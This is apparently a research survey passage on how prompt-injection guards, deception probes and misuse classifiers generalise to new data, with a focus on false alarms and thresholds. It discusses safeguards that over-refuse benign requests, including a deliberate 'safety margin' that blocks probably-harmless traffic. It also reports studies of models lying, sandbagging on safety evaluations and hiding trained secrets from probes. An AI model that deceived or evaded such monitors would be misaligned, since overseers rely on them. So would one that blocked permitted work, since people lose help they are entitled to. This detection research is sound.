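Guards that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Detection was less consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA. A guard's results on one set of tool outputs therefore seem to predict its false alarms on other sets better than they predict which attacks it will miss.

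PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which helps explain its excellent result on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with these familiar attacks and 55.8% of those with the other nine, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attack strings that Liu searched for, but it did include documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the particular attacks. Horizon-Labs's success alone can't establish this, because the two detectors also differ in design, but PIGuard's similar results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks support it.

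Another way to handle different kinds of input is to tell the detector where the text came from. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* argues for using this kind of information, and the guard Sheltron accepts a source label. In Liu's tests, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labeled "other", but only 10.6% and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results. At a fixed false positive rate of 1%, however, the more specific label reduced detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% and raised it on τ-bench only from 92.3% to 95.2%. Much of the drop in false positives apparently came from lower scores overall, so a higher threshold could have achieved it too.

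## Deception probes and lie detectors outside their training data

Training data for a deception probe is harder to label than data for an injection guard. A tool output either contains planted instructions or it doesn't, but a false statement may be a mistake, a joke or a line in a play instead of a lie. Most researchers who build deception probes avoid this problem by telling a model to lie. The resulting statements are easy to label, but the probe may learn to recognize the instruction instead of the lie.

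### The Apollo Research probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two datasets. One pairs factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. In the other, the model plays characters who have a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone, as described in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026).

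The tests used more realistic deception. In one, a model acting as a trading bot can trade on an inside tip, against company policy, and then has to report to its boss. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat.

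These two results use different benign data. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the same kind of scenario, while the threshold was set using Alpaca. The 1% false positive rate therefore applies to requests like Alpaca's, and honest trading reports might exceed the threshold much more often.

The detection rate is also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate from 96% to 73.2%. If deceptive scores follow a bell curve, raising the threshold by only about 1.1 standard deviations would cause this drop. *AgentDecept* reports a steeper drop for a probe for falsified claims by tool-using agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the falsified runs at a 2% false positive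 rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%.

Several later studies also rely on Alpaca. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of three detectors so that each flags 1% of Alpaca samples, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 10,000 Alpaca samples for the same purpose. Setting a threshold this way does not show whether a probe flags most fiction. The threshold may also be too low for real chatbot users, as thresholds set on Dolly were in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

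Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did report false alarms. Their probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, according to Natarajan and colleagues, partly because of how it combined token scores and partly because of spurious correlations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) notes that the Apollo team did not consider such probes robust enough to be a defense on their own.

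### How much depends on the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B to see which design choices matter. They varied the honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options for each choice, which was uneven because the team wrote 57 instruction pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma.

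The kind of factual statement, such as a simple fact or a chain of cause and effect, explained only 2.5% of the variance. The effect is probably small because the same statements appear after both instructions, so they never help the probe predict the label.

They also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original Apollo instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate examples, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

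The 0.797 is optimistic because it relies on choosing each best-scoring probe after seeing the results, but luck doesn't explain all of the gains. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where the type of deception was known in advance, the probe matching that type beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

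Matching improved the AUROC most on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know, raising it from 0.374 to 0.697. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, even the better probe would catch only about 6% of the lies at a 1% false positive rate.

A developer who doesn't know which type of lie to expect could run all 16 probes. If each had a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate could be from 1% to 16%, depending on how much their false positives overlapped.

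### Honest answers that score as lies

An AUROC of 0.374 means the original probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why. The system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the model's failure to do what its role required.

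Von Klinski and colleagues tested this idea with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They asked three models about 100 yes-or-no questions per persona and collected a false answer from the persona and a true one from the ordinary assistant. They first scored each answer after the system prompt that produced it. Then they placed the true answers after the persona's prompt as well.

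Both tests use the same false answers and their prompts, so the scores for false answers do not change. Any fall in AUROC must come from true answers that now score as more dishonest.

In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, the model had to use square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which was correct, and "[11]", which was not. An AUROC of 1 in the table means that a probe always rated the true answer as more honest. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B:

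| Probe training data | True answers after assistant prompt | True answers after persona prompt | True answers break format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, characters with motives | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chats differing only in the final reply | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
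| Von Klinski and colleagues' own set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes fell below chance when the true answers followed the persona's prompt. All five earlier probes in the table fell below chance on the formatting test, evidently because they scored disobedience as evidence of lying.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoided this by adding questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. They supplied both a right and a wrong answer to each question and labeled each by whether it was correct. The obedient answer in these examples is false, so a probe can't classify them correctly by treating obedience as honesty. The resulting probe had an AUROC of at least 0.900 on all three models in both persona tests. Its perfect score on the formatting test is less impressive, since they designed the training data to remove that shortcut.

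The "Did you lie?" probe probably still relies on other shortcuts. On the newer model Gemma 4, it was almost perfect on the formatting test and on two other tests for known shortcuts, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true answers followed a persona's prompt.

The moved answers are also artificial, because a model playing a flat-earther would rarely say that the Earth is round. Still, they resemble an important benign case, in which a model stays honest despite an instruction to mislead. Developers want that behavior, so a monitor that flags it raises a false alarm.

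### New lies that detectors miss

Missed lies are easiest to identify when a study reports the share of lies flagged at a fixed threshold, because that share doesn't depend on the honest text. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports it for lies that a model was instructed to tell and for spontaneous lies, told without that instruction. The detectors separated instructed lies from truthful responses with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model.

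One would expect this if the detector had learned to recognize the instruction. It could also happen if the spontaneous lies were subtler, or if some were mistakes rather than lies.

Cooney and colleagues studied models trained to keep a secret. One model, for example, believes that the user is female and relies on this when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The benign cases are honest answers to similar questions, such as whether it knows the user's age. The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. The medians were:

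| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies by trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy combines missed lies and false alarms into one score. The Apollo-style probe's score of 0.52 means that it flagged lies only about 4 percentage points more often than honest answers, but it doesn't show how often the probe flagged either.

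The threshold seems to account for part of this failure. On the trained models, the Apollo-style probe still had a median AUROC of 0.75. If the scores for honest and deceptive responses followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, but the threshold set on Alpaca gave 0.52.

Training the models to lie may not explain why this probe had trouble detecting their lies. Its balanced accuracy was still close to chance when Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to give the models the secret about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version (0.85), so training probably does explain its decline.

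A language model that judged the trained models' written reasoning as well as their answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the team had removed any lie whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief, which made the judge's task easier.

### Why varied styles helped and varied lies did not

Two studies reached opposite results on whether more varied training data helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but failed when the style changed. Across eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English, the mean AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

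Training on ordinary text and four of the styles fixed the problem. The new probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four styles. The failure therefore came from narrow training data, since a linear probe trained on a few styles also worked on unfamiliar ones.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, varied the type of lie. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Some models denied abilities they had, some agreed with a user's mistake, and others gave a false reason for an answer. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a response was a lie, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

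Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on familiar types from 0.60 to 0.95, with most of the improvement coming within the first 400 examples. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Combining more datasets did not help.

The results probably differ because every deceptive example in the style experiment came from an instruction to give false answers. If honest and deceptive answers both appear in pirate talk, the style doesn't help a probe tell them apart, and the contrast between the honest and deceptive instructions remains in Shakespearean English. Changing the type of lie changes that contrast. A detector trained on several types can learn a separate cue for each, such as "claims to be unable" or "agrees with the user", without learning anything the types share.

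A simple example shows how many types might be needed. Suppose each type of lie has its own cue of strength c, every lie also has a common trace of strength t, and honest answers have neither. The linear boundary with the widest gap, fitted to k types, gives a new type of lie the score

2kt² / (c² + kt²) − 1.

The probe flags it only if the number of types, k, exceeds (c/t)², where c is the strength of the cues and t is the strength of the common trace. If the cues are twice as strong as the common trace, five types are enough. If they are four times as strong, 17 are needed. If there is no common trace, no number of types is enough. Adding more examples of the same types never helps.

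This formula doesn't apply directly to the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues, which were fine-tuned language models rather than linear probes, but their results fit the same pattern. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII tasks worked well on models that deliberately played bad chess, which also involves a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Some types of deception may have no common trace. For example, a model that picks an answer because a star marks it and then gives another reason may have no access to the real cause. Nothing in its activations would then mark the explanation as a lie.

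The success with styles may also be narrower than it looks. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* acknowledges that 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. If so, even a perfect detector of false answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.80 to 0.86, because it could not distinguish correct answers labeled deceptive from correct answers labeled honest. The probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have detected the instruction to lie. Training on varied styles apparently made them better at recognizing that instruction in unfamiliar styles, which is a different task from recognizing lies the model was not told to tell.

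More varied instructions are not enough either. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo-style probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Other researchers try to keep only the components of activations that transfer between datasets, as Mahadik and Skapars do with directions derived from personas.

### Whether roleplay is a lie

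Some of these errors depend on how researchers label roleplay. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a MASK prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, in the style of a novel. MASK labels this response dishonest, although the model may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction. When asked who would write prompts like this, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

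The trading test behind some of Apollo's best results has the same problem, because the model plays a bot called Alpha. A high AUROC on this test could mean that the probe detects deception, or that it detects characters who deceive.

A prompt may also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was not a lie. By contrast, a model playing a character from the MASK benchmark almost always dropped the role when told it could stop.

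Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's false statements as lies if they contradict what the ordinary assistant would say, because the user receives the same false information either way. This choice has a large effect on the false positive rate. When a user requests a flat-earther's monologue for a comedy sketch, a detector that matched their labels perfectly would flag the monologue's false claims. Those flags are all false positives if requested fiction counts as benign.

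It seems better to base the label on whether the reader knows the model is performing. The person who requested the monologue knows this. But if a company gives its assistant a flat-earther persona without telling users, someone who sincerely asks about the shape of the Earth will be misled. The words and activations could be nearly the same in both cases, so a probe may not distinguish the cases without information about who requested the persona.

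### Errors in the labels

Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both prompted lies and lies by models trained to tell them. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings, but incorrect labels may explain some of this. In an early version of one setting, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question, says that the correct answer will help build a weapon, and requests a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that the model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said that it had done so deliberately, which is hardly an attempt to deceive. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the setting, but Cooney and colleagues still found errors in its labels.

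Models trained to lie may not actually be lying, because training may change their beliefs or teach them to give certain answers automatically. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. One earlier model, trained to secretly believe that the user is female, assumed a male user in 23% of the tests where gender mattered. If it has no stable belief about the user's gender, its denials may not be lies, and a probe that doesn't flag them may be correct.

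Hopkins and colleagues first labeled their data by comparing a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed, including 46% in the setting where models defend their own earlier statements. GPT-5 was not always right either. It matched a human reviewer's judgment on all ten examples of models agreeing with the user, but on only six of ten examples from games.

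Random labeling errors can't easily explain the poor results on new lies. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 1 − e. An AUROC of 0.95 on familiar lies therefore suggests that at most about 5% of those labels were wrong at random. For a perfect detector to score 0.70 to 0.75 on new lies, 25% to 30% of the labels would have to be wrong.

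Systematic labeling errors could explain more of these failures. If the training data for a setting label every change of persona as a lie, a detector can learn to recognize changes of persona and score very well on more data from that setting. It would then miss other kinds of lies and flag honest roleplay.

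## False alarms in production traffic

Network operators faced varied benign traffic long before language models existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why hardly anyone used machine-learning anomaly detectors to protect real networks, despite years of research. They blamed the serious consequences of errors, a shortage of training data, alarms that operators struggle to interpret, the difficulty of evaluating detectors soundly, and the enormous variety of normal traffic. Even within one network, data volume, connection lengths and the mix of applications can change greatly within hours, so a detector has no stable pattern of normal use to learn.

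Sommer and Paxson noted that a bad book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, while every false alarm from a network intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike any of them.

The detectors that Google and Anthropic describe for their own models avoid this last problem because they learn from examples of misuse or work from a written description of it. But they still have to avoid flagging whatever harmless requests people send.

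### Four kinds of benign data at Google

Kramár and colleagues built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used four kinds of benign data:

| Benign data | Content | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Chat and coding traffic, plus data used to train Gemini | Yes | Yes, without coding | Yes, coding only |
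| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions labeled by experts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests combined with public code, over 900,000 tokens on average | No | No | Yes |

The ordinary prompts differ between stages on purpose. User traffic for training came from one Google product, and traffic for the other two stages came from another. Because the threshold was set without coding prompts and tested only on coding prompts, a low false positive rate can't come from fitting the threshold to the test data.

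Both ordinary test sets consist of coding requests, so the results don't show how often the probes flag fiction, email or long contracts. Because the paper also gives no false positive rates for the data used to set the threshold, we can't tell how much the change from chat to code affected the rate.

To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on hard negatives 2. They used the same weights to calculate each detector's overall test error, and the published figures fit this formula:

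test error = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57,

where F is the mean false positive rate on ordinary prompts, M is the mean share of attacks missed and H is the mean false positive rate on hard negatives. When Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acts as the judge, these are about 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives a test error of 2.0%.

The weights make one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic count as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then for every 10,000 requests, one point of false alarms is about 100 false alarms and ten points of missed attacks is a tenth of a missed attack. Under this formula, 1,000 false alarms are therefore as bad as one missed attack.

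The data used to set the threshold contained no hard negatives, so the weight for hard negatives affects only the test error. The false positive rate on hard negatives therefore depends on a threshold chosen only to balance false alarms on ordinary prompts against missed attacks. An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the design the team later selected flagged 2.0% of short hard negatives instead of 6.7%, but missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%.

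### How the length of a text affects false alarms

The rule for combining token scores matters much more in a text of 900,000 tokens than in a short question. Suppose two in every million harmless tokens score above the threshold, independently of one another. If the detector uses the highest score in the text, the chance of a false alarm on n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000002)ⁿ.

That is 0.2% for 1,000 tokens and 83% for 900,000. Averaging avoids this but can hide a short harmful passage.

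Kramár and colleagues compared several rules between these extremes:

- **Moving average:** the probe keeps a running score, in which each new token counts for half, and uses its highest value.
- **Attention:** the probe averages all the tokens but learns to give some of them more weight.
- **MultiMax:** the probe has several "heads", each of which scores the tokens in its own way. It takes the highest score from each head and adds them up.
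- **Rolling attention:** the probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

Rolling attention is less sensitive to isolated peaks than the moving average. If one token scores 10 and all the others score 0, the moving average reaches 5, while a ten-token average with equal weights reaches only 1.

The table shows false positive rates on the four kinds of benign data. The last column shows a possible downside of a low rate on long prompts.

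| Detector | Short ordinary | Long ordinary | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
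| Attention, also trained on long text | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 55.4% |

The MultiMax probe with 20 heads and the linear probe that averages scores have almost the same false positive rate on short ordinary prompts. On long ordinary prompts, the MultiMax probe flags 82% and the averaging probe flags 0.5%, but the averaging probe also misses 99% of the attacks in long text. A developer who tested only short prompts would not see either failure.

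More heads give a text more chances to produce a stray peak, but that can't fully explain the 82%. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of long ordinary prompts, and doubling the heads would raise that rate to only about 15% if it just doubled the number of independent chances.

Some of the difference may be due to luck in training. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on the validation data, which they also used to set thresholds. For one design that takes maximums, the median test error was 7.6%, the chosen run's was 4.5% and the best run's was 2.2%. The validation data contained no long prompts, so choosing runs this way did little to exclude those that would raise false alarms on long text.

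The selected probe, which used rolling attention, flagged 0.7% of about 33,000 short ordinary prompts and 1.2% of 812 long ones. Its training data included only 1,206 ordinary benign prompts and no long text.

### Hard negatives and the language-model judges

The selected probe flags short hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Training on hard negatives evidently didn't remove the problem. The paper doesn't report results for a probe trained without them, so we can't tell how much they helped.

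The rates for hard negatives are also imprecise because the test sets appear to be small. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 149 short and 61 multi-turn examples, in which case the selected probe would have flagged 10 short examples and 7 multi-turn ones. Its true false-positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

Large language models did no better than the selected probe on short hard negatives, even though they can identify a request's purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many as the probe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same number. The smaller Flash Lite flagged a quarter of the short hard negatives.

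Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for the judges, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms on ordinary prompts. As with Fomin's judges, new wording mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

### Whether design or training data matters more

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a detector needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across all these kinds of input. For length alone, the table suggests either can be enough. An attention probe trained only on short text missed 88% of the long attacks, while one also trained on long text missed 1.3%. Rolling attention got nearly the same result without training on long text, which cost 22 times as much.

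Taken together, the results suggest that a detector needs both a suitable design and diverse benign training data. Rolling attention fixed most of the trouble with length, but the selected probe still raised many false alarms on security conversations, and no design did best on every kind of data. The conclusion seems plausible, but a direct test would vary the range of benign training data while keeping the design fixed, which the study does only for length.

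### Sending uncertain cases to a second detector

A *cascade* runs a detector that uses little compute on every request, and a second that uses more on the cases the first can't classify clearly. In Google's version, the first detector is a probe with two thresholds. It accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model.

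The false positive rate of such a cascade is

P(above the upper threshold) + P(between the thresholds) × P(the language model flags it),

with all three probabilities calculated for benign requests, the last one only for those that reach the language model. Suppose 0.2% of benign requests score above the upper threshold, 5% fall in between and the language model flags 4% of those. The overall rate is 0.2% + 5% × 4%, or 0.4%. A single threshold at the lower value would have flagged 5.2%.

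Kramár and colleagues found that the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a lower test error than either alone. The paper reports that 8% of cases were passed from the probe to Flash in the main text, but about 3% in an appendix for the same setting. At either rate, the combination cost a small fraction of running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

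A cascade reduces false alarms only when the second detector correctly classifies the cases where the first is uncertain. Flash flags 14% of short hard negatives when it classifies all of them, and it may well misclassify the ones the probe is uncertain about. The study doesn't report the cascade's false positive rate separately for each kind of benign data, so it doesn't show whether the cascade reduces false alarms as much on security questions as on ordinary coding requests.

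### Refusals by Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates for similar safeguards on its own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another language model generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Permitted content might include explanations of high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, and the researchers consider such entries essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

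The constitution therefore provides a way to produce hard negatives on demand. Sharma and colleagues also trained on harmless requests and answers collected from contractors instead of real users. An early prototype refused far too often. A later version, designed to block information on chemical weapons, led to refusals in 19 more of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

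*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor, measured in a "shadow deployment" in which the classifiers scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The successor is also a cascade. A probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to refuse. More than 99% of the traffic that the probe escalates therefore gets through, whereas the probe alone would refuse all of it at the same threshold.

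The drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement. The same paper reports a rate of 0.073% for its own implementation of the earlier design, so most of the drop came before the new cascade. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final version, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final version takes much less compute to run.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the earlier design and one of the intermediate ones so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Both refused a smaller share of production traffic. This is the opposite of what Tehabsim and colleagues found with thresholds based on Dolly, and it supports setting thresholds with real users' conversations.

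These classifiers also have to limit stray peaks in their scores, because they check an answer while the model is writing it, and one flag stops the rest. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. In a harmless text, a position that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so training concentrates on the peaks that would cause false alarms. The researchers tested these changes at a fixed refusal rate, so the benefit appears in their results as fewer missed attacks rather than fewer false alarms.

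A refusal rate of 0.05% can still be a serious problem for a small group. If 0.5% of traffic concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals were of those requests, one in ten of them would be refused. The paper doesn't break down refusals by subject, but it says the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Safeguards on models released in 2026

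Safeguards on newer models cover more subjects and trigger more often. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and usually passed flagged requests to a less capable model.

The 5% for sessions is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for requests, because a session can include many requests. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 5% of 50-request sessions would be interrupted.

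Some of these interruptions are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they block requests that are probably benign to miss fewer harmful ones. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than earlier models. The announcement also says a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

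Anthropic lists debugging, secure coding, log analysis and questions about historical vulnerabilities among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. Users can also trigger a safeguard without typing anything suspicious because, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. The benign data relevant to these classifiers therefore includes much of the web as well as people's questions.

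Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The help page says that, as of September 2026, false positive rates were lowest for biology, attempts to copy the model and work on developing language models. It tells users to expect high rates of switching in cybersecurity. Neither document gives the false positive rates.

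The low rate for biology came after Anthropic retrained the classifier on harmless uses, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic produced the new training data by revising the classifier's constitution with feedback from experts. This is probably the best production evidence that training on hard negatives reduces false alarms. But the 85% measures the drop in all rerouted biology requests, not in the false positive rate, and some of the drop may reflect a decision to allow more requests.

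OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem, warning that monitors on its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex might affect developers and security professionals while it was still calibrating its classifiers. The warning didn't include an estimate of how many people would be affected.

### What company data cannot show

A refusal rate includes correct refusals of harmful requests as well as false positives, so it only sets an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused. If the system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly refused. To find the actual number, someone has to examine the refused requests and decide which were harmless.

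A small team could estimate the false alarm rate by reviewing every refusal, since a million requests with a refusal rate of 0.05% produce only 500. Estimating missed cases is much harder because they are among the other 999,500 requests. If 50 of those requests were harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would more likely than not contain none.

Reviewers may also disagree about which requests are harmless, especially in security and biology, where the same question can come from a defender or an attacker. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of their labels are wrong. They label their ordinary prompts benign as a group, which makes little difference when a probe flags 0.7% of them but would matter more for a classifier that flags 0.05%. At that rate, even one real attack per 10,000 prompts could account for a fifth of the flags.

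The false positive rate can also depend on how a false positive is defined. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block, and it discusses the deliberate safety margin separately. But Anthropic counts very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives in its August 2026 biology announcement. Under the first definition, a company could lower its false positive rate by widening the range of harmless requests it intends to block.

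Outsiders can't answer these questions because users' conversations are private. Sommer and Paxson faced the same obstacle with network traffic, which organizations rarely share because it contains sensitive information. Even the companies may lack the data they need. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models, partly to help find false positives. User reports also help, but people are far more likely to complain about a wrongful block than about a harmful request that went through.

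Independent testers' experience with Fable 5 suggests that the average false-alarm rate hides large differences between kinds of prompts. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Benchmarks contain many more difficult technical questions than ordinary traffic does, so these testers probably triggered the safeguards far more often than a typical user would. Testers can send their own harmless prompts to learn which subjects trigger a classifier, but only the company knows how often its users ask about those subjects.

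## Trials of changes meant to make detectors hold up

Outside researchers don't have access to users' conversations, so they test detector improvements on public datasets. Most of these tests focus on new attacks or new lies, and few check whether a detector with a threshold set beforehand accepts harmless text from a new source.

### Asking the model to classify the input first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction after the user's message, such as a request to start the reply by saying whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the last token of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the user as usual. Because the model reuses its stored computations for the message, the 29 extra tokens add very little computation.

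To find out which part of the instruction matters, David and Fomin compared seven versions in a leave-one-dataset-out test with 13 datasets. The table shows the average change in AUROC on the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts, where one point is 0.01:

| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
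| "Read the message carefully" | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Make a decision, in ordinary prose | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking for a classification, whatever the criterion. This conclusion seems too broad, since classifying by length made the Llama probe worse.

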